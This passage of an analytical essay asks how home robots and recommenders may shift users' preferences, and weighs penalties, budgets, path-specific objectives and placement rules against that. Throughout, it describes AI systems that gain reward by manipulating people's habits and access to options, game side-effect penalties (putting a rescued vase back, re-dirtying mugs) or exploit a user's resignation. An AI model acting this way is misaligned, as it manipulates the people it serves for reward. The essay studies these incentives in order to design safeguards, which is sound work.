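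The samples also favour people who were willing to adapt. The Turkish users already had robots at home, Fink and colleagues avoided households with no interest in one, and Sung and colleagues recruited through referrals to people who might be interested. A randomised trial in Japan, which Vrain and colleagues cite, avoids this problem. In it, Mizobuchi and a co-author found that people who received a robot vacuum spent more time on activities such as cooking and other cleaning. This suggests that the robot itself can lead to more cleaning, but people may have cleaned more simply because they had more time.

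Relying on people's own reports adds uncertainty too. Fink and colleagues warned that people who write down every time they clean may clean more than usual. In Oxford, people kept the diary before and during the trial, so some of that effect should cancel out, and the app recorded the robot's running time. In the follow-up, people instead had to remember the previous seven days, so their answers could easily miss a big monthly clean.

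### How to tell the explanations apart

A better study would assign robots at random, photograph the floors regularly instead of relying on diaries, and continue well past the first two months. It would then take the robots away. That would be a variation on the restored-layout test, with the researchers removing the reason for the layout and watching whether people keep it. The main explanations predict different results:

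| Explanation | While the robot stays | After the robot goes | Furnishings chosen for a home without a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair trade | Floors stay clear | Clutter soon returns | Same as before |
| Novelty | Clutter returns within months | Little further change | Same as before |
| Habit | Floors stay clear | Floors stay clear for a while, then clutter returns | Same as before |
| New preference | Floors stay clear | Floors stay clear | More open floor, fewer rugs |

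The last column matters because some changes are hard to undo. People are unlikely to rebuild a bathroom threshold after the robot has gone, so a missing threshold is weak evidence of what they want. To learn what people want, researchers could ask them to furnish an imaginary flat before the robot arrives and again after it leaves, and offer to return any rugs in storage.

Another group of households could get a human cleaner who moves the clutter and vacuums as often as the robot does. If their standards rose too, the cause would be living with clean floors rather than having to clear them for a robot. To test for learning, researchers could keep the floors clear for a week in some homes that have no robot, then see whether the residents continued to keep them clear.

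The Oxford study unintentionally came close to testing how households responded to losing the robot. The researcher collected the robots after 30 days, then gave five back through a prize draw. Four of the five households that didn't win bought the same model, one of them before the draw. These purchases show that the households wanted the robot, but not that they wanted different floors.

Four of the ten homes had no robot in use at the follow-up. One had never got another, and the other three had stopped because of renovations, a house move or a malfunction. These reasons had little to do with how much they valued clean floors, so the comparison is fairer than one with people who had rejected the robot. People in these homes spent no more time cleaning floors than they had originally. If a month or more with the robot had permanently raised their standards, they should have been cleaning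 more. This evidence is weak because it comes from four homes and people's memory of one week, and it doesn't show whether they still kept clothes off the floor.

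## Defining a preference-shift penalty for a home

The robot vacuum studies couldn't fully distinguish people who had come to want clear floors from people who kept them clear because doing so was now useful. A designer who wants to penalise a robot for changing what people want has to make that distinction automatically, for every object in a home. The penalty needs an estimate of what people want now, a baseline for what they would have wanted otherwise, and a formula that turns the difference into a number. Each of these is harder in a kitchen than in the recommender simulation.

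### Telling preference from access cost

Under the choice model in the teapot example, the odds of tea depend on only two differences:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{tea})}{P(\text{coffee})} = (u_{\text{tea}} - u_{\text{coffee}}) - (c_{\text{tea}} - c_{\text{coffee}})$$

A record of the woman's breakfasts in one layout gives only the left-hand side of the equation. If that value is −1, she may prefer tea by 1 but face an extra access cost of 2 for tea, or she may prefer coffee by 1 and have both drinks at hand.

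The same problem appears throughout inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out people's rewards from their behaviour. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed exactly how much of the reward function remains undetermined when the person plans ahead. Take a household with $n$ possible situations and $k$ actions in each. The reward function has $nk$ unknown numbers, but behaviour supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. Even a perfect record of behaviour therefore leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one for how good each situation is in the long run. If the woman skips tea, the record wouldn't be enough to tell whether she dislikes tea or dislikes being late for work after a slow breakfast.

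Cao and colleagues proved that if the same rewards drive behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, an observer can recover those rewards up to an added constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made "sufficiently different" something that can be calculated, by showing that a matrix built from the two environments must have rank $2n-1$. In a home, the environments would be two layouts, so a designer with a good model of the kitchen could check whether a planned rearrangement would be informative before disturbing anyone. A few rearrangements might be enough. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small, logarithmic number of experiments.

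All of this assumes that the rewards stay the same while the environment changes, which is what a preference-shift penalty is meant to check. The assumption is reasonable for a test that lasts a few days, but becomes less so the longer people live with each layout. It also depends on why the high shelf is harder to use. If reaching it only takes more time, moving the pot changes how the kitchen works but not the rewards. If reaching up hurts, moving the pot changes the reward for making tea, so the two layouts no longer share one reward function.

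Economists have a version of this problem because shoppers can't choose what they never notice. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) points out that a choice can be determined entirely by the options a person had, in which case it isn't evidence of their preferences. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) describes the common solutions: get separate information about the options, find some variables that affect only the options and others that affect only preferences, or make stronger assumptions about how people choose. A robot has an advantage with the first two because it has a log of where everything stood, and on the morning after it moves a pot, the move has probably changed access to the pot but not yet taste. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) offers some support for that. In an experiment that varied how hard it was to consider the options,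 what people considered changed with the difficulty, while the data were consistent with stable preferences.

### Restored layouts, accidents and questions

A restored-layout test separates the effect of access from a change in preference. In the teapot example, the log odds of tea are 1 with the pot beside the kettle and −2.5 with it on the high shelf after habit has set in. When the pot is moved back beside the kettle, they rise to −0.5. This rise of 2 is the effect of the pot being harder to reach, and the remaining drop of 1.5 from the original value is the change in preference.

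The test is slow and disruptive. One home needs about a month in each condition to distinguish 73% of mornings from 38% by the usual standards for a trial. A habit can start fading within a month, so the test would partly erase what it was measuring. A company could instead restore the layout for a few days in each of several hundred homes. That would show how much its robots shift people on average, but not whether a robot has shifted this particular woman. The test also has the bias discussed earlier, since habit and new knowledge both look like preference until someone checks for them.

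Moving one thing at a time helps, because the result is much harder to interpret if the pot and the pods swap places on the same night. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) proves that variation specific to each option can identify both what people prefer and what they consider, even if they are more likely to consider what they already like.

A robot could also plan its tests. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer a person towards situations where her actions reveal her goal. A tidying robot might put the pot and the pods equally near when it was most unsure which she preferred. But each test also rearranges her home for the robot's benefit, and a robot that tested constantly would annoy her as well as influence her.

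Accidents can change a home or routine without anyone having to set up an experiment. A dishwasher breaks, a guest puts everything away in the wrong cupboard, the robot goes off for repair, or the family spends a week in a rented flat where the kettle, tea and coffee share one shelf. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow, 2010) used this sort of variation on a large scale. It matched the groceries that 38,000 American households bought with where the shoppers had lived. Popular brands differ between states, so people who move encounter different products, prices and advertising, while their past stays the same. About 60% of the gap between the old state's buying patterns and the new state's closed as soon as people moved. The remaining 40% took more than 20 years to halve.

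So a change of surroundings can have most of its effect at once and still leave a large part of people's preferences almost unchanged. Bronnenberg and colleagues define brand preference as willingness to pay, which includes what shoppers have learned about a brand. Their method assumes that movers were like other people in their old state before they moved, and they checked this using earlier purchases. The equivalent assumption often fails in a kitchen. If the woman pushes the teapot to the back of a cupboard because she no longer likes tea, her preference changed the layout, and an analyst who assumed the opposite would wrongly conclude that the layout changed her preference.

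Asking someone "If both were next to the kettle, which would you have?" takes less effort than either method. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) lists the usual drawbacks of asking: people may not report their preferences accurately, and the wording can influence them. Kanwal and Tran add that the question can help form the preference.

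Still, effort distorts the log of what she drank and wording distorts her answer, so the two are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. I expect a sensible design would have the robot ask her often and restore a layout only where her answer and the log disagree.

### Five baselines

A shift is a departure from something, and researchers who study side effects have already found out how badly the choice of that something can go. Side effects are unwanted changes that a machine makes to its surroundings while doing its job. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave an agent the score

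$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state has departed from it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. They tried several baselines in small grid worlds, and the faults they found all have domestic versions.

**Preferences at installation** are the easiest baseline to measure, if someone measures them before the robot starts work. But this baseline penalizes the robot for every later change, whoever caused it. One of the grid worlds contained a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three penalties led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the world could never return to that state once the customer had eaten it. If a daughter takes up the piano two years after the robot arrives, a robot with this baseline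 would score better by discouraging her from playing, for example by letting laundry pile up on the keys.

**A robot that moves nothing.** With inaction as the baseline, the agent did not interfere with the customer eating the sushi, since that would have happened anyway. A different fault appeared when the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under some of the penalties, the agent lifted the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because inaction would have left it broken. A robot rewarded for washing mugs could likewise lower its penalty by dirtying them again.

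A designer has to decide when the imagined inaction begins, because if the robot stops tonight, the teapot stays on the high shelf where the robot put it last month. If inaction begins at installation, someone has to guess what the kitchen would look like after a year without a robot, during which the owners would have kept rearranging it themselves. If it begins tonight, the teapot's place on the high shelf is already part of the baseline and adds nothing more to the robot's penalty.

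Krakovna and colleagues favoured the later starting point, which they call stepwise inaction, because it penalises each action only once and removes the motive to put the vase back. To catch delayed effects, they compared simulated futures with and without the action. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can still fail. An agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. After that, the broken vase counts as the default, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door.

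Habit could have the same role as the wind. The robot would be penalized for the predicted habit on the night it shelved the pot, and would gain nothing by taking the pot down a week later, while the habit could still be prevented. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with inaction from the beginning, but in a home that again means guessing how a year would have gone if the robot had done nothing.

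Doing nothing is a strange default in a household that relies on its robot. The 2018 paper gives the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so a penalty measured against inaction overlooks coffee spilled in the car. If the robot has done all the washing-up for a year, two months of inaction might mean takeaways every night, and almost any other influence on dinner would look mild.

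**A robot that returns things to where the user last put them** still cleans and tidies, so the home used for comparison stays in order. For one careful person living alone, it may be the best of the five. But people's placements soon depend on the robot's. The tea drinker takes the pot down, makes tea, washes the pot and puts it back on the high shelf, because that is its place now. The log then records the shelf as her choice. Owners of robot vacuums similarly folded up their rugs to suit the machine. The robot would also return a mug to the floor by the sofa if someone had left it there.

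**Random placement.** This is the literal copy of the random recommender. Ashton and Franklin found the reasoning behind that baseline promising but the execution lacking, and it gets much worse in three dimensions. A random video costs a viewer a moment to skip. Random placement puts the teapot in the bathroom, the pods under a bed and the knives within a toddler's reach. The tastes that people developed in such a home would be tastes for whatever needs the least equipment, and no company could collect the data, because nobody would live there. (Randomly choosing between two equally sensible shelves is a good way to measure access cost, but it's a different thing.)

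**Similar homes without a robot.** These homes already include growing children, new jobs and owners who rearrange their own kitchens, so a designer doesn't have to simulate those changes. But people who pay $20,000 for a robot differ from those who don't. A company with a waiting list could solve this by delivering in random order and observing the homes still waiting, if their residents agreed. The results would hold for the average home but wouldn't show what this woman would be drinking by now without the robot. The comparison also counts every effect of owning a robot, so if people used the time they saved to take up baking and came to love it, that would count as a shift. The comparison would end once everyone on the waiting list had a robot.

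The last two realistic candidates have different uses. A company could use delayed delivery to find out whether its robots shift people's preferences at all. The robot could use the user's own placements as a guide from night to night, as long as the log separates placements made before the robot's first move from those made after it.

### Scoring the teapot

Suppose someone has solved these problems and chosen the tea drinker's initial preferences as the safe shift. The recommender distance is then the value of her drinks by her current preferences minus their value by her initial ones. The formula has no term for access costs, so the table omits them. The last column adds the two values, which gives the penalised objective with equal weights and without the random recommender's term.

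| | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Distance | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pot left beside the kettle | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0 | 3.46 |
| Pot just moved to the shelf | 1.27 | 1.27 | 0 | 2.54 |
| On the shelf, after habit | 1.96 | 1.08 | 0.89 | 3.04 |
| Back beside the kettle, after habit | 1.81 | 1.38 | 0.43 | 3.19 |

When the robot first shelves the pot, the distance stays at 0 because her preferences haven't changed, but the average value of what she drinks drops from 1.73 to 1.27. The penalised objective also falls, from 3.46 to 2.54, because it includes the value of her drinks as well as the distance.

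That protection is easy to lose. Carroll and colleagues had it because their objective already included the user's value, but the teapot robot is rewarded for making drinks successfully. Without a penalty, shelving the pot raises its score from 0.55 to 0.80. If a designer subtracts the distance from that reward, a weight above about 0.41 would make the state after habit worse for the robot than leaving the pot alone. But the robot would still gain reward in the weeks before the habit formed, and might do best by taking the pot down just before the user's tastes began to shift, then shelving it again later.

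Another odd feature of the penalised objective is that it rises from 2.54 to 3.04 as the habit forms. If the pot is already on the shelf and has to stay there, a robot with this objective scores higher when the woman comes to like coffee.

The figure of 0.89 is also less reliable than it looks, because choices reveal only the difference between her utilities for tea and coffee. Later utilities of 0.5 and 1 would produce the same breakfasts as 1.5 and 2, but the distance would be −0.11. This is the "added constant" in the theorems, and it matters only when someone compares the same person at two times. In the recommender simulation, all the preference vectors had the same length, which kept the scale fixed, but nothing fixes the scale in a home. A designer could set the average utility of the two drinks to zero in each period, which gives a distance of 0.64 and leaves the four rows in the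 same order. This assumes that she likes hot drinks in general as much as she did before.

### A separate term for access

Since the distance can't see the shelf, the penalty needs a second term that can. A simple version is

$$A = \sum_i w_i \max(c_i - c_i^{\text{base}},\, 0)$$

where $c_i$ is the person's access cost for option $i$, $c_i^{\text{base}}$ is its cost in the baseline layout, and $w_i$ is how often she chose it before the robot changed anything. For the shelved teapot, $A$ is 0.73 × 2, or 1.46, and it stays at 1.46 after she gives up on tea. If the weights followed her current use instead, the term would be 0.54 at first and 0.15 after the habit, so the robot's penalty would shrink as the woman gave in.

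The robot's score is now its success rate minus $\nu D$ and $\kappa A$, where $D$ is the distance. With $\kappa$ at 0.25 and $\nu$ at 0, shelving the pot scores 0.44 at first and 0.54 after the habit forms, compared with 0.55 for leaving it alone. The access term by itself is therefore just enough to make shelving the worse choice. The distance still matters for the last row of the table, because the robot could take three months of penalties, bring the pot back down, and then have a success rate of 0.74 with $A$ at zero. A $\nu$ of 0.45 would remove that gain.

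The term resembles the relative reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues, which averages how much harder it has become to reach each possible state:

$$d_{\text{RR}}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here $R(x; s)$ is 1 if the agent is in state $s$, and is multiplied by a constant factor below 1 for each step the agent needs to get there from $x$. With the paper's factor of 0.99 and one step per second, a teapot 5 seconds away has a reachability of 0.95, and one 35 seconds away has 0.70. Without this factor, both would score 1, and moving the teapot to the shelf would carry no penalty.

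The reachability measure needs two changes for a home. In the grid worlds, it measures what the agent can reach, but a tall robot can reach a high shelf that the tea drinker may not. In a home, it has to measure what she can reach, allowing for a bad shoulder if she has one. It also needs weights, which Krakovna and colleagues suggest as an extension, because a teapot matters more than most other things in a cupboard. Past use alone isn't quite the right basis for those weights. The 2020 paper argues that side effects matter because people may want to do something else later, such as play a violin nobody has touched since March or cook with a spice nobody has tried. A small minimum weight for everything would keep those things within reach.

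One large gap remains. The odds of tea depend on the difference between the two access costs, so the robot could leave the pot where it is and make coffee easier. If a hot cup of coffee waiting on the counter at seven saves her effort worth 2, she has tea on 27% of mornings, just as with the high shelf, but $A$ is zero. Penalising reductions in access cost as well would close the gap, but people buy robots to save effort. Krakovna and colleagues likewise point out that penalties that count changes in both directions can get in the way of desirable change.

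### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit in place of a penalty. With a penalty, a large enough reward can pay for any shift. With a limit, a policy that goes over it isn't allowed, whatever it earns. They compare a policy $\pi$ with a baseline policy $\pi_0$ at each time $t$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

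Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preference state and $d$ is a measure of distance. The policy has to satisfy both

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t$$

$B$ is the total influence budget, and $\delta_{\max}$ is meant to limit how fast preferences move.

Nobody can observe $\theta_t$, so Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people would choose in a fixed context. For the tea drinker, that could be a kitchen with both drinks beside the kettle. She would choose tea there on 73% of mornings before the habit and 38% after it, a gap of 0.35. This comparison avoids the problem of the added constant, since choice probabilities don't depend on it. It also makes the restored-layout test part of the definition rather than an occasional check.

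The total grows each day by the size of the gap. If the budget $B$ is 10, a lasting gap of 0.35 uses it up in 29 days, and a gap of 0.02 uses it up in 500. Any permanent shift, however slight, exhausts the budget if the robot stays long enough, so $B$ makes sense only for a stated period.

Kanwal and Tran want the second limit to control how fast the gap grows, but as written it caps the gap's size at each moment. With $\delta_{\max}$ at 0.05, the woman's taste for tea could never move more than five points from the baseline, even over ten years. Limiting the speed would mean capping the change in the gap from one day to the next. Using averages is another weakness, because if a policy is equally likely to turn someone towards tea or coffee, the expected preference may not move, and the budget then records no influence.

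Like the distance, the budget doesn't register the shelf until the habit forms, because until then her choices in the fixed context don't change. It also has the same baseline problem, which Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open. They suggest that the right comparison for an educational system might be a human tutor. For a home robot, the equivalent would be a human housekeeper, who also decides where the teapot goes. That seems a fairer standard than an empty house, but housekeepers differ a lot, and somebody would have to choose one as the standard.

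### People who ask to be changed

One of the two authors, Ashton or Franklin, dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A robot that moved the mushrooms to the front of his fridge and cooked them well would be doing him a favour. But a rule based on his initial preferences would penalise the robot if he came to like them.

Ashton and Franklin conclude that causal analysis cannot separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones without information about people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. They also point out that people care how a change comes about, so someone may want to like mushrooms and still object to being tricked into it. They suggest that a system explain the likely effect in advance and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers.

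The penalty can accommodate this if a request moves the reference point. The safe shift for mushrooms then becomes the taste he asked for, and the robot is penalized for missing it or changing something else along the way. Without this exception, the penalty could do harm. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) warns that a rehabilitation robot may stick to exercises the patient already finds comfortable, because that keeps engagement high, and avoid the harder ones she needs. Penalizing changes to her preferences would further encourage this.

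Requests raise their own problems. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could first change the meta-preference and then change the preference with full consent. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable, but nobody knows how much harder they are to shift. One person's request may also affect everyone else in the home. *Relational Appliances* (2026) reports on a robot that promotes healthy eating from inside a refrigerator, which people other than the requester will also open. A hidden person operates the robot for now. The planned next steps include studying its effect on diets over weeks or months and adapting its persuasion to people's goals and household roles.

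### Shifts that come from learning

A penalty based on people's choices would also penalize a robot when those choices change because people learned something, as the Bonn canteen guests did about vegetarian dishes. Kanwal and Tran handle this by representing beliefs separately from preferences and requiring only that the system doesn't make people's factual errors worse. If a robot led someone to a better breakfast, the penalty would then exclude the part of the change that came from learning.

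This still leaves a measurement problem, because beliefs are as hidden as preferences. Asking people works better here than usual, since they can often say what they learned. Where it matters, a company could tell people what they would have learned from the rearrangement, without moving anything, and see whether they change in the same way. If they do, the rearrangement only informed them more slowly.

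### Several people in one home

The distance can be negative, so if it is summed across a household, one person's score can cancel another's. If the tea drinker's distance is 0.89 and her partner's is −0.89, the total is zero. Setting negative distances to zero and penalising the largest one would prevent this. The same rule suits the access term, which should use each person's own reach. However, the limits on the robot would then depend on whoever in the house is most easily influenced, and those limits would apply to everyone.

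It's harder to say what the baseline is for any one member of the household. Suppose the partner comes to like the robot's coffee, and the woman starts drinking it to keep him company. She might never have changed if the robot had tried to influence only her. Kanwal and Tran accept that preferences in a shared environment develop together and that separate calculations for each person can't capture this. Comparing whole households, as with the waiting list, would at least include such effects, but it wouldn't show who influenced whom.

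### Adaptive preferences

The most serious objection predates robots. In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a good arrangement if those wants adjust to circumstances. He used the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. People now use the term "adaptive preferences" for desires that have adjusted to what is available. The teapot table shows the difficulty, since by her current preferences the woman is better off after the habit (1.96) than she was before the robot touched anything (1.73).

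Adapting isn't always a mistake, though. The preface to the reissued *Sour Grapes* (2016) notes that a Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately try to want what the world offers, and that this can be rational. The fox is different because a blind process changes his desires without his awareness. Luc Bovens drew the distinction differently in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), arguing that people who plan their own character end up with preferences that fit together, while the fox doesn't. Bruckner went further in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), arguing that many preferences other philosophers dismissed as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing.

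Bruckner's argument counts against any penalty that always pulls people back to their initial preferences. Someone who injures a shoulder, gives up tennis and comes to love swimming has adapted to what is possible. Under such a penalty, a robot would score better if that person still missed tennis, which would be cruel.

But nobody can restore the swimmer's shoulder, while the robot can bring down the tea drinker's pot in seconds. So it makes sense to give access more weight than distance, and to restore the option before judging the preference. If she knows that the robot's shelf got her started on coffee, has the teapot beside the kettle again, and still chooses coffee, it's hard to see what a further penalty would protect.

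## Limits on what the robot may move, learn from or be rewarded for

A preference-shift penalty needs an estimate of what someone wants, which is hard to get in a kitchen. Designers could avoid most of that work by restricting how far into the future the robot counts reward, which effects earn reward, which records it learns from and what it may move. Moving the teapot to a high shelf is a useful test case because it increases the robot's reward twice, first by making tea harder to reach and later by changing the tea drinker's habits.

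### Shorter reward horizons

A robot that plans only a short time ahead has no reason to try to change what people will want later. If the woman complains about the shelved pot, for example, the robot needs about 71 mornings to break even, so it would lose by shelving the pot if it planned for fewer.

Without the complaints, a shorter horizon barely helps, because the robot already gains at the first breakfast, which falls within a one-day horizon. The myopic recommender also shifted its simulated users' preferences, though less than the long-horizon one. Designers could score the tidying before anyone comes down to breakfast, for example from a photo of the kitchen at midnight. The robot would then gain nothing from her choice of drink, but it also couldn't learn that it had left the pot somewhere annoying.

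A short horizon can even encourage bad influence, because it leaves out later harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but makes users trust the recommendations less. A recommender that counts only the next click will always choose clickbait. A longer horizon may prevent this, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Similarly, a robot rewarded only for the family's approval that evening could tidy the kitchen by sweeping everything on the worktop into one drawer, even if the family then had trouble finding the scissors all week.

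Short horizons cause no interruptions, but they make a robot less useful, because it would have no reason to soak beans overnight or descale the coffee machine before it clogs. A company would also reintroduce a long horizon if it chose between software versions by their three-month ratings.

### Rewards that bypass preferences

Designers could instead keep the long horizon and give the robot no credit for what it gains by changing people's preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed this for any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose.

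Their method starts from a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, with nodes for the agent's action, its reward and whatever lies between. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, used such graphs to work out what an agent could have an incentive to observe or control. An incentive to control something is possible only if arrows lead from the action to that thing and from there to the reward. In the tea drinker's kitchen, the robot's placement of the pot can reach its reward by two routes:

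$$\text{placement} \to \text{access} \to \text{drink} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{placement} \to \text{access} \to \text{drink} \to \text{taste} \to \text{later drinks} \to \text{later reward}$$

A path-specific objective leaves the route through taste out of the calculation. It scores a placement $a$ by the total reward

$$U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy the robot will follow afterwards, $\bar a$ is a default action, such as leaving the pot alone, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is how her tastes would have developed after the default action. Everything else responds to what the robot really did. The robot may still change her tastes, but the change adds nothing to its score.

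In one test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent takes the long way. But if the person is already in the river, the agent takes the short way, even if its own random action put them there.

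The table shows what happens in the teapot example without complaints. The figures are average scores per morning.

| What the score counts | Pot beside the kettle | On the shelf, at first | On the shelf, after habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every successful drink | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Success if her tastes had stayed the same | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Success if her choices of drink had stayed the same | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

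Holding her tastes constant in the robot's calculation removes only the gain from habit, so the robot would still shelve the pot. The method works better when she complains, because the calculation assumes she will keep wanting tea and so keep complaining. Shelving the pot then scores 0.26 a morning, compared with 0.55 for not shelving it, however many mornings the robot plans for.

The last row treats her choice of drink, rather than her taste, as delicate. The robot then gains nothing from having the pot on the shelf and can raise its score only by making better drinks. This variant needs a count of what she drank at breakfast before the robot arrived, rather than an estimate of her preferences. The count goes out of date if her doctor tells her to drink less tea, for example. But if the designer updates it using mornings when the pot was on the shelf, the robot scores 0.80 wherever the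 pot is and has no reason to bring it down.

Drawing the diagram for a real home takes a lot of knowledge. The woman might stop complaining because she is resigned to the shelf, while still liking tea as much as ever. If the designer marks only taste as delicate, the robot can still gain reward through her resignation. The designer also has to specify how her tastes would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how tastes change, or freezing them at their current value. Even freezing them requires knowing that value, so this safeguard still involves some estimation of preferences. For effects that take more than one time step, experiments alone can't supply the missing numbers, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

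Removing the incentive also does not prevent accidental influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in the simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues. The objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But the drift continued because the simulated users come to like whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

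The method is therefore safe only where actions taken without an incentive to manipulate people rarely do harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A kitchen probably doesn't meet this condition, because any layout that stays the same for months makes some habits easier than others. A robot that keeps the coffee pods on the counter because they fit there may change what people drink, even though it gains nothing from the change.

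### Leaving the robot's placements out of its data

A tidying robot can also stop treating where it put things as evidence of what people want. That would correct the error in the mug example, and the robot only has to label each placement as its own or someone else's.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a stricter proposal by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a system learns its reward from what would have happened if it had not acted. Filtering the log does not achieve this, because the robot's moves still affect where people put things themselves and how often they use them.

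The main drawback is a shortage of data. In ten nights, the robot records three entries for the mug and none for things the woman never touches, and the more it tidies, the less its owners put away themselves. It could rely on placements from before its first night, but *Responsible Personalisation* warns that a system that keeps old data indefinitely may serve a person who has since changed. The review describes selective forgetting as a way to keep a robot's model of its user relevant. In a home, though, forgetting the oldest data would delete the only placements the robot couldn't have influenced. The robot could ask occasional questions to fill the gap, but that would interrupt people.

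### Rules for moving things

The most direct safeguards restrict what the robot may do with an object, whatever it has learned. Each has a different cost:

| Rule | Cost in usefulness | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Return each object to where a person last stored it | The robot can't improve a bad layout | A question about each new object |
| Ask before a lasting move | Improvements wait for an answer | One for each proposed move, unless the robot groups them |
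| Keep a log of every move | None for tidying, but it creates a detailed record of private life | None |
| Offer one-step undo | The robot sometimes has to redo its work | None until someone uses it |

Under the first rule, the robot can't shelve the teapot, because the woman keeps it beside the kettle. But the rule has to distinguish storing something from putting it down, so owners could mark which surfaces count as storage. *Responsible Personalisation* calls this kind of user-chosen setting "customisation". Customisation may be more transparent than letting a robot infer what people want, but it takes effort and disadvantages people who lack time or technical confidence.

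Whether the robot should ask before moving something depends on how long the move will last. Suppose a question takes ten seconds to answer, and one move in ten is as unwelcome as shelving the teapot, which wastes half a minute on each of the 73% of mornings when the woman wants tea. Not asking then wastes an average of about two seconds a day, so asking saves time if the move lasts more than about five days. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore the annoyance of being interrupted.) By this measure, the robot should ask before giving the teapot a new permanent place but not before moving a tray out of the way for the night.

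A log of the robot's moves is most useful when each move seems too small to object to. An entry count showing that the robot put the pot on the shelf on 22 nights out of 30 makes the pattern obvious. The log also provides the old layout for a restored-layout test. It might show who takes which medicine, so the household should control who can read it.

Undo should bring the teapot back down and stop the robot from moving it again. In the Oregon thermostat pilot, people often overrode a temperature without restoring the old schedule, which is like bringing the teapot down but leaving the robot free to move it again. An undo also shouldn't reduce the robot's reward, because the robot would then benefit when people gave up on undoing its changes. It can store "teapot beside the kettle" as an instruction without attaching a score.

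Like the penalty on access costs, these rules don't stop a robot from influencing people by having coffee ready. So owners would also need to choose which drinks it prepares, when it does chores and what it maintains.

### How much control people want

Some owners might find all this control more trouble than it's worth. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people recruited at an American university to imagine using four versions of a home robot called Stretch. They rated each version on six questions, covering matters such as control, predictability and responsibility, with answers from 1 to 5. The average measured their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. A statistical model fitted to the answers gives these predictions:

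| Version of the robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user operates it | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it by demonstration, then it works alone | 2.5 |
| It works alone, using the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| A professional operates it remotely | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the professional |

Involving a third party lowered the control rating by 2.0 points, compared with 0.9 for autonomy. So people expected to keep a fair amount of control over a robot that works alone, provided they had taught it themselves. This is a reason to let owners set the placement rules. It also suggests that the remote expert sessions 1X offers with NEO could reduce owners' sense of control unless they trust the expert.

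The participants then ranked the robots for different tasks. The two autonomous versions were the most popular for watering plants and fetching the mail. Of the participants who stressed that these tasks were low-risk, over 90% ranked an autonomous version first. For fetching medicine or preparing a snack for a child with allergies, people overwhelmingly preferred to operate the robot themselves and ranked the manufacturer-programmed version last.

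Tidying a kitchen seems closer to watering plants, so many people would probably let a robot do it without checking with them and might resent its questions. But the tasks in the survey were single errands, while a robot could influence someone's habits over months through actions that are each harmless. People may want little control over each action and still object to the cumulative effect. The survey doesn't show whether they would, because it had no questions about tidying and nobody used a robot. All 21 participants were also aged 18 to 34, and 18 were women.

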